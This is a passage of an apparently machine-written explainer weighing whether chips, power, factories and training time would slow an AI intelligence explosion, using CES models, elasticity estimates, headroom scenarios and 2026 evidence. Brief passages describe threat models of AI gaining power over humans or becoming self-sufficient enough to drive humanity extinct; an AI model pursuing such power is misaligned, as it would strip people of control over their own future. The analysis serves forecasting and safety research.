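# Would physical infrastructure limit an intelligence explosion? The arguments, and the Neanderthal analogy as a test case

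## What the dispute is about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. AI systems can rewrite software in hours, whereas chips, power stations, laboratories, robots and mines take months or years to build. Researchers disagree about how far this difference would slow an intelligence explosion. Some argue that even an intelligence far more capable than humans would have to wait for concrete to set, chip factories to open, robots to be built and clinical trials to finish. Others argue that it would find ways around these delays, much as *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals without starting from better infrastructure.

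*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, gives their differing estimates of when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems would have enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes for *Understanding AI*, has a median estimate of fifty years, with less than a 10% chance in the first twenty and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

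Lee bases his forecast on cases such as Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus. When he reported on it six years before the conversation, the robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee cannot say exactly why. Waymo has working driverless cars but still needs years to build up its fleet. Cotra replies that robots are probably limited more by their brains than by their bodies, so better AI would itself loosen the constraint. She adds that very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and develop small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Both forecasts rest on judgement. Lee's cases show how slowly human firms, with thin margins and regulators to satisfy, deploy machines that already work, but they are weaker evidence about firms with far more capable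 engineers.

### Explosion, takeoff and the three loops

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the argument depends on this process repeating, with each AI system better than the last at creating its successor.

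Good's reasoning concerns the design of better machines, not their manufacture. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, observes that software minds could supply blueprints for better computers, but machines in factories would still have to make them. Hutter separates an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, from an outward explosion, which turns ever more matter into computers of fixed efficiency. The first is limited by the best computer that physics allows, and the second by the supply of usable matter. Even if these limits are distant, progress towards them could be slow, and the dispute over infrastructure is mostly about the speed of that progress.

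This is usually called takeoff speed, meaning how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and to its effects on the world. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario at the fast end, called "foom", in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Infrastructure would hardly affect the rise of such a system, although it might still affect what the system did next.

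Most current work assumes that computing power does matter, and asks which part of its supply AI could improve. The research organisation Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguishes three feedback loops:

- **Software loop:** AI improves algorithms, data and training methods on the chips that already exist. The main delay is the training of a new leading model, which takes about three months, though fine-tuning an existing model takes much less.
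- **Chip technology loop:** AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which respectively design chips, manufacture them and make the machines that print them. Better chips then run better AI. Factories must first adopt the new technology and print a stock of chips, which takes many months.
- **Chip production loop:** AI and robots build more chip factories, with the mines and power plants that supply them, and so produce more chips. A new chip factory takes years.

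Forethought expects automation to reach software first and chip production last. Software work is wholly virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data for it themselves, while chip production needs capable robots all along the supply chain. Even if the software loop is weak, the hardware loops could therefore still drive an intelligence explosion, though they would start more slowly. Forethought estimates that each loop has room to improve by many factors of ten. It also expects the delays to shrink as AI advances, which sceptics about infrastructure doubt.

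### Four things that could grow fast

"Progress" in this debate can mean growth in AI capability, technical knowledge, industrial output or power over other actors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes between intelligence, technology and industrial explosions. Power needs a separate category because an actor can gain it without producing anything.

A halt in chip production would hold back industrial output at once, but AI capability could go on rising for some time if AI kept needing less computing. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade, which has the same effect as adding chips. How long capability could keep rising without new chips is uncertain, because researchers achieved that rate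 while their supply of chips was also growing. Ord cautions that a gain in efficiency gives a company more AI workers of the same quality, which Ord calls a labour explosion, while a true intelligence explosion would also make each worker cleverer.

How much technical research depends on physical infrastructure varies by field. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results that needed computing and little else, including a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. A shortage of laboratories does not slow such work. In medicine, however, *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* predicts that a "datacenter of geniuses", largely separate from the rest of the economy, will not figure out how to cure Alzheimer's disease. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also allows that some technologies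 may not speed up until an industrial explosion has begun, because researchers will lack the physical infrastructure for experiments.

The research group Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), finds the same gap in a forecast by Cotra, who expects superhuman AI systems to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that automated AI research would quickly make AI far better than human experts, but it finds almost no work on how hard the technologies themselves are to develop. A nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, no matter who makes it. The lack of such work leaves Cotra's forecast unsupported but doesn't show that it is wrong.

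Industrial output means physical goods, buildings and machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes it from economic growth as measured by GDP. Physical constraints can limit industrial output however good the AI is. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of a job. Somebody still has to be there to do the remaining 1%, and a modern economy has many such places. A missing worker limits the mine's output but doesn't make an AI system in a data centre any less capable.

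An AI system could gain power over other actors before it has much industrial capacity. Lee grants that one could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could do everything humans do. A shortage of robots would then limit the system's independence more than its control. Other kinds of power require robots. Cotra regards self-sufficiency as a requirement for any AI that would drive humanity extinct, since it would need human workers to keep its power plants running until it was self-sufficient. Industry can also be the source of power. Forethought warns that a nation with a lead in AI and robotics could turn a fast industrial explosion into a decisive economic and military advantage.

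People who appeal to physical limits often have different items from this list in mind. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, a study first posted in 2025, used language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme. On the question of how quickly decisive AI capability can emerge, they catalogue 21 chains on the optimistic side. Five of these appeal to infrastructure, bottlenecks or material resources:

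| Argument in the catalogue | Chains | What the limit holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised computing infrastructure takes years to build, so society has time to respond | 2 | AI capability and its spread |
| Science consumes exponentially more resources for linear output, and self-improving AI would meet the same friction | 1 | AI capability and technical knowledge |
| Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI | 1 | Industrial output |
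| AI cannot sustain itself without human infrastructure, so it would die out if civilisation collapsed | 1 | Power over humans |

The right-hand column applies the fourfold division above and is not part of the study. In ten of the remaining chains, the argument is simply that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. The counts reflect who came on one podcast and what they chose to talk about, and Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether the arguments are sound. Their more useful finding is that, in the existential-risk debate as a whole, about two-thirds of the root disagreements concern causes and forecasts and only 19% concern present facts. Better data on today's chip factories would not settle a dispute about causes and forecasts unless people also agreed on how the factories constrain everything else.

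### The infrastructure argument

The case for a slow takeoff has a simple form:

1. Progress needs physical inputs, such as chips, electricity, laboratories and robots.
2. Thought cannot replace these inputs, however good or plentiful it becomes.
3. The inputs expand slowly, at the pace of construction and manufacture.
4. So progress as a whole goes slowly.

The conclusion follows only if "progress" means the same thing throughout the argument. Showing that the premises hold for drug research does not show that they hold for mathematics or for the software loop. The argument also assumes that existing inputs are already fully used. An input is a bottleneck when it is so scarce or slow that adding more of the other inputs raises output very little. An input with plenty of spare capacity can expand slowly for years before it becomes a bottleneck.

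*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) quantifies this slack as physical headroom, which is the computing capacity that exists when software first reaches human-level AI, divided by the capacity which that AI requires. In one illustration, the headroom is 2, superintelligence requires 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and physical capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. Capacity runs short partway between the two levels and has to grow fiftyfold to reach superintelligence, which takes about sixteen years at that rate. These figures are assumptions, and the timing depends mostly on the growth rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware has recently improved by about 1.5 times a year and that spending on it has grown by about 2.5 times a year. If both trends continued, a fiftyfold increase would take about three years. How "slowly" physical inputs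 expand can therefore change the result by more than a decade.

The claim that thought cannot replace physical inputs is best known for its application to AI research. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), sceptics of self-improvement believe that researchers must eventually test their ideas in computing-intensive experiments, so extra thinkers without extra chips achieve little. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone, although Forethought takes that possibility seriously.

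According to the Neanderthal reply, *Homo sapiens* started with no better infrastructure than the Neanderthals, yet outlasted them because it was more capable. It could get more out of the same surroundings and build what it lacked. By the same reasoning, AI that is more capable than humans could overtake them without first having its own factories, mines and power stations.

The reply concerns power over other actors and gives little indication of how many years the change would take. Its strength depends partly on what gave *Homo sapiens* the advantage. Competitive exclusion, in which one population displaces a slightly slower-growing one that lives on the same resources, would require only a small edge but could take many generations. If the advantage lay in cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people build up by learning from one another, individual intelligence may explain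 less than the reply implies. Either possibility is relevant to the step from slow infrastructure to slow change overall (line 4).

The software loop tests whether progress needs more physical inputs at all (premise 1), because it runs on existing chips. The claim that thought cannot replace those inputs (premise 2) depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarce input caps output, no matter how much of the other is available. The claim that inputs expand slowly (premise 3) depends on doubling times, such as the time in which a population of robots could double, and on whether machines that build machines could shorten them. Generation time, which is how long one full turn of an improvement loop takes, can slow progress even when chips are plentiful. Ord proves that capability cannot approach infinity at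 a finite date unless generation time rapidly falls towards zero, and a three-month training run would keep it well above zero.

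## When one scarce input holds back the rest: the case of computing power

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into output. In the debate over AI research, the usual choice is a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It turns computing power, K, and researchers' labour, L, into research effort, F:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

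The weight on chips, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is roughly the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of chips to researchers when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra chips add nothing. At very high values of σ, either input can almost fully replace the other. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use its limit, the Cobb–Douglas function K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

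Suppose chips and researchers have equal weight, the stock of chips stays fixed, and AI raises the number of researchers a millionfold. Let K, L and F all start at 1. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). As L grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so output approaches but never exceeds 2. At σ = 1, output is the square root of L, which is 1,000. At σ = 2, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000)², or about 250,000.

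| σ | Output after a millionfold rise in researchers | Ceiling on output with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | About 250,000 | None |

Chips are a bottleneck in each of the first three rows, yet the ceiling ranges from 2 to 512. The ceiling also depends on the weights. At σ = 0.5, it would be 10 if chips had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Without estimates of σ and the weights, we can therefore predict almost nothing about the speed of progress from the fact that chips are a bottleneck.

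### From research effort to an explosion

AI researchers usually test an idea by training models with and without it, often at several sizes, and each run occupies chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, includes this need for chips in a model of algorithmic progress. In the model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate θ × A^φ × F^λ, where θ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later progress. When φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

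The feedback comes through labour. Once an AI system can replace a human researcher, total labour is the human staff plus all the copies of the AI that the company's chips can run. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, and the copies find better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu hold the number of chips fixed and ask when the growth rate of A would rise without limit:

- **If σ is below 1:** only when φ is greater than 1.
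- **If σ equals 1:** when φ + (1 − γ)λ is greater than 1.
- **If σ is above 1:** when φ + λ is greater than 1.

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and extra copies stop helping as effort nears it. Growth could then explode only if past discoveries made later ones easy enough to find (φ > 1). In that case, a fixed team of humans could have produced an explosion without AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

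Progress that falls short of an explosion in this mathematical sense could still be very fast. In the row with σ = 0.8, research effort can rise about sixteenfold. If no effort goes to waste (λ = 1), algorithmic progress that would take a decade at the original level of effort would then take seven and a half months. The limited supply of chips would still prevent an explosion, but governments and competitors would have little time to react.

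### Estimates from four AI companies

The definition of σ suggests estimating it from how companies change their purchases as prices change. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research computing per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing, allowing for fixed differences between the companies. The slope of that relationship, on a logarithmic scale, is the estimate of σ. The method assumes the companies minimised their costs and that AI did no research work of its own before 2025.

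The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make the two easy to substitute. An alternative specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. It therefore replaces chips with the number of such experiments that a company can afford, which falls as the largest models grow. The estimate is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

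Both estimates are based on the same purchases. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from wages towards computing. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so in the baseline the companies were moving towards the input that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because the models grew so much. Measured this way, the companies were spending a larger share on an input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

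The data cannot show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years, so they set it at one-third of training computing throughout, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs as a control should have left the estimate unchanged. Instead, the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero.

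Whitfill and Wu also reran the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. This is true of the frontier-experiment version, where the estimates stay near or below zero, but the baseline estimates vary more. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49 (standard error 0.67), and pricing computing differently gives 0.89. The second estimate is just below the critical value of 1, but its standard error of 0.10 means the true value could easily be above 1. Even σ = 0.89 would not imply slow progress, because with equal weights it would cap research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level.

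The sample is also limited because all four companies gave each researcher more computing power as it became cheaper. An intelligence explosion driven by software would instead spread a fixed stock of chips over a rapidly growing population of AI researchers. The CES function assumes that σ is the same in both directions and at every ratio of computing power to researchers, but data from these companies cannot test that assumption.

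### The case against an explosion from software alone

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher, reaches a sceptical conclusion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* without estimating σ. Thorstad defines a bottleneck as a single obstacle that hinders further improvement until someone overcomes it, and argues that one is enough to slow growth. Algorithms consist of many processes, such as search, calculation and storage. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the remaining tenth, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Hardware raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because better machines require mines, factories, capital equipment and a great deal of electricity. Thorstad accepts that all these could improve, but finds it implausible that they could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

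Thorstad is criticising the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through many factors of ten. One model he cites, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months and approaching infinity at 18 months. A single process that resists improvement is a serious objection to such a model, but a weaker one to a shorter burst of progress. The limit in Thorstad's own example is a tenfold speed-up, and speeding up AI research tenfold would be an enormous change. If engineers could speed up 99% of the work, the limit would be a hundredfold. The argument does not establish what share of the work they could realistically speed up.

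Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He points to Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept up this pace only by expanding its research enormously, as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. The same figures can support a more optimistic reading. At that pace, output doubled about 21 times over the 43 years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of output, which matches the figure Forethought uses for hardware research. Progress can accelerate even as research productivity falls, if the output feeds back into the research and more than doubles each time the input doubles.

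Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, place more weight on the history of AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they argued against an explosion from software alone on the grounds that algorithms have improved alongside rapid growth in computing power. Companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so we can't tell from past progress what the researchers could have achieved with a fixed stock of chips. An earlier survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho found it possible that φ + λ exceeds 1 in AI research, although Whitfill and Wu note that the evidence is mixed. Their disagreement with people who expect a software explosion is therefore largely about σ. If chips and researchers are strong complements, even high returns to research effort would not produce an explosion.

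### Getting more research out of the same chips

One reply is that researchers can run smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu account for this in their frontier-experiment model with a factor x, which measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a leading model is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000 and a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed x leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged because it raises the ceiling only once. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation so that the ceiling kept rising as their numbers grew.

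The benefits of some discoveries may not show up in small experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers algorithms whose benefits increase with the size of the training run. He gives a made-up example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model at a time, makes a training run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could not keep moving to the larger runs where new algorithms of this kind become useful.

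Davidson accepts that this counts against a software explosion but expects the effect to be small. Companies may credit better algorithms with gains that actually required larger training runs. He guesses that they measure algorithmic progress every few months. If so, the size of their runs changes little between measurements, and the error is small. His guess is about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the data that would test it.

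With more labour, a company can also choose its experiments better, by analysing each idea at length and testing only the most promising. How much this saves depends on how much computing power now goes to uninformative experiments. If researchers learned nothing from nine runs in ten, perfect selection would raise the chips' useful output tenfold. Further gains would have to come from learning more from each run.

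More efficient algorithms save more computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training computing needed for a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more. It also reports that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Falling requirements help if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, since each experiment then needs less computing, but not if experiments have to keep pace with the best models. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms make experiments and the leading training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

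To find where such gains come from, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. This is well below Epoch AI's several-fold estimate. Such a gap would be expected if many improvements help only in large training runs. The experiments also relied on public recipes and relatively easy tests, so they may have missed progress inside companies.

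Greater efficiency also makes AI researchers cheaper to run. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall may reflect cheaper chips or lower profit margins. To the extent that it comes from software, a fixed stock of chips can run a rapidly growing number of AI researchers. Labour then becomes abundant much sooner than experiments do, which is when σ matters most.

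### How far each loop could run

Even an accelerating feedback loop will eventually approach a physical limit. Forethought estimates the distance to that limit in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. The distances below are in factors of ten, so 12 means a trillionfold increase. The probabilities are Forethought's estimates of how likely progress would be to accelerate once AI had taken over the work, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation or war.

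| Loop | Room for growth (factors of ten) | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Chance with the earlier loops included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | About 6 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | About 5 using energy captured on Earth | 80% | 90% |

The software figure rests on a comparison with the human brain. Forethought supposes that developers would first train an AI on a par with top human experts using 10^29 operations, whereas a human learns with about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would therefore gain five factors of ten. The other seven come from a very uncertain estimate of how far software could surpass the brain. Chips could gain about two factors of ten within the current technology. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed for ordinary, irreversible computation. Capturing all of the sun's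 output in space would add nine factors of ten to chip production.

If capability continues to rise with effective compute as it has in recent years, Forethought expects software alone to deliver about four advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Chip technology would add about two more, and chip production another two to five. These limits are too distant to help much in predicting the next few years. For that period, it matters more whether software can get anywhere near its limit on existing chips. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain, and hardware loops then start slowly and eventually become extremely fast. In that scenario, a shortage of chips would separate two periods of rapid growth.

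Forethought puts the chance that software progress accelerates at about 50% because its central estimate is close to the threshold. Davidson and a colleague estimated that each doubling of cognitive input yields 1.2 doublings of software output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if the value is above 1 and slows down again if it is below 1, so the range includes both outcomes.

### When software outruns the hardware

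Some capabilities may require more chips than exist, however good the software becomes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, describes this case in its physical-headroom model. In the model, an AI system can operate only if existing infrastructure can supply the computing it needs. As before, superintelligence requires 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. In Burtsev's main example, software alone would take nearly twelve years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

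Burtsev compares three levels of headroom at the moment when software first reaches human level:

- **Headroom of 8:** capacity has to grow another 12.5-fold, which takes about ten years. Hardware stays ahead of software throughout.
- **Headroom of 2:** the fiftyfold growth in capacity takes almost four years longer than the software does.
- **Headroom of 0.75:** there are too few chips even for human-level AI, which arrives about fourteen months late. Superintelligence arrives nearly eight years later than software alone would allow.

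Hardware matters much more when software improves faster. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from human level to superintelligence in less than half a year. A headroom of 8 would then be far too small, because capacity would still need about ten years to grow 12.5-fold, and nearly the whole transition would be spent waiting for hardware.

All of these numbers are assumptions, as Burtsev states. The most important is the hundredfold computing requirement, which already allows for any savings from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing needs fall threefold a year, and at that rate efficiency gains could cancel out a hundredfold requirement in a little over four years without any new chips. People who expect a software explosion anticipate even faster gains, while sceptics expect the gains to fade when the supply of chips stops growing. The model can be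 used to work out what would follow from either view, but not which view is right.

### What the evidence from 2026 adds

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's base models predict text they have not seen. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures the errors in its predictions, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

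*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would instead suggest a slowdown, because each further increase in computing power normally reduces loss by less.

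More chips, better algorithms and better data can all reduce loss, and a chart of loss against time does not show how much each contributed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the change in loss to chips. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied the human research accumulated over those two years, and then used its spare computing power for several larger training runs. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

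*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains details that fit this account. Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve steadily with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, which had a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore get at least some of the later improvement by building a larger model. A firmer estimate of how much chips contributed would require knowing how much computing went into each model, as well as its loss.

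If gw is right, OpenAI was using up spare physical capacity. Growth of this kind can be steep, but once the spare chips are in use, further growth depends on new ones. If efficiency gains caused most of the improvement, the record is better evidence for a strong software loop. The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and that OpenAI concedes its test data are limited. A change in how the models split text into units may also have distorted comparisons, but it came with GPT-4o, well before the break in 2026.

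Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes AI systems useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a corresponding curve for Anthropic, which also falls over time, and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much loss misses for models that anyone can download. Among such models with the same loss, scores on a broad index of capability rose about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as scores at the frontier of these models. Progress therefore continued during the long flat stretch in OpenAI's record. A limit on pretraining would slow such progress but not stop it, as long as companies had computing power for other kinds of training.

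METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. According to Davidson's summary in *Updates from METR report* (2026), progress at Anthropic sped up roughly twofold, while the growth of its training computing power did not speed up. METR guesses that AI caused most of the change. If σ were close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiment estimate, extra AI labour should have produced almost no acceleration. Davidson concludes that the result counts against the most extreme bottleneck view. He still finds it plausible that chips would cap progress at several times today's pace, and a twofold speed-up is too small to test that.

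Even this conclusion calls for caution, for two reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR ruled out other causes. Reinforcement learning may also explain the acceleration instead. The forum user nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also sped up about twofold that year, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, so it could be the same one-off gain, only later. If so, the episode is weak evidence about whether AI labour can replace chips.

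### Power, buildings and permission

A software explosion that ran short of chips would have to wait for new data centres. Burtsev notes that leading AI systems need electricity, cooling, networks and buildings, all of which expand at the pace of construction. Thorstad argues that chips also face tightening limits. Packing more transistors into a given area raises the energy flowing through the circuit, which can overheat it, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Total energy supply is a more distant constraint. Forethought's estimate for chip production implies that the energy available on Earth could support about 100,000 times more computing, even without better chips or software.

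Regulation could become an obstacle much sooner, by delaying the construction of data centres, factories and power plants. If an explosion depends on building up industry, Forethought expects it to favour places such as China and the Gulf states, where regulation is more permissive and the industrial base is strong.

Strictly regulating construction would slow the growth of computing capacity but leave existing chips running. Its effect on an intelligence explosion would therefore depend on how much headroom remained. If regulation cut capacity growth in Burtsev's model from 25% to 20% a year, then with a headroom of 2, the wait for a fiftyfold increase would lengthen from nearly sixteen years to nearly twenty. With a headroom of 8, hardware would no longer keep up with software all the way to superintelligence, but the delay would be less than a year.

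## How short each cycle of improvement can get

A company with all the chips, electricity and researchers it needs still has to wait for its training runs to finish. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) therefore list slow processes separately from scarce computing power among the frictions that could hold back an explosion. They add that direct evidence is lacking on how much these processes matter.

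Delay and scarcity partly overlap, because a company can finish a training run sooner by spreading it over more chips. But each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips eventually stop helping. The training time that they can't remove is part of the loop's generation time. Ord borrowed this term from the study of epidemics, nuclear chain reactions and populations. For humans, it is the average age of parents when their children are born.

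### Growth that reaches infinity

Many models of self-improvement use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant, and r measures the strength of the feedback. When r is 1, growth is exponential, so A doubles at regular intervals. When r is between 0 and 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

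If r = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, with time in years, A takes six months to reach 2, another three months to reach 4, and another six weeks to reach 8. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds one year, so A passes every finite level before the year is out. For any r above 1, A passes every finite level in a finite time, because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor and so have a finite sum. Weaker feedback therefore only delays the singularity, as long as r stays above 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec's 2003 paper, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, puts it at year 2 for an r of 1.5 and at year 100 for an r of 1.01.

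In Whitfill and Wu's notation, r is φ + λ when AI researchers can easily substitute for chips. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues use imply an r of about 1.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the same equation reaches infinity after 19 months. The tenth doubling would take about 12 days, and all the later ones would have to fit into the few remaining weeks.

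Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. An equation with a singularity, a date at which capability becomes infinite, must stop describing reality before that date. It can still describe the earlier years well, just as exponential growth describes a population well until food runs short.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. If dA/dt = A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Ord suggests this might happen if each of A researchers contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. In continuous equations, this kind of growth occurs only in a very narrow range of cases, because raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time.

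### Improvement in steps

A better training method speeds up research only after someone has trained a model with it and put that model to work, whereas the continuous equation implies that every gain feeds back at once. Ord compares this delay with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are so short that a continuous equation describes them well enough, but steps in AI research can last for months or years.

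To allow for this, Ord replaces the continuous equation with one that moves from cycle to cycle:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, its next values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule reached infinity within a year. In the stepwise version, A is still finite after any finite number of cycles, because each cycle adds a finite amount. To reach infinity by a certain date, the loop would have to complete infinitely many cycles before then.

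Ord's theorem states when this happens. A singularity occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The times taken by all the cycles add up to a finite total.
2. Capability rises past every finite level as the cycles continue.

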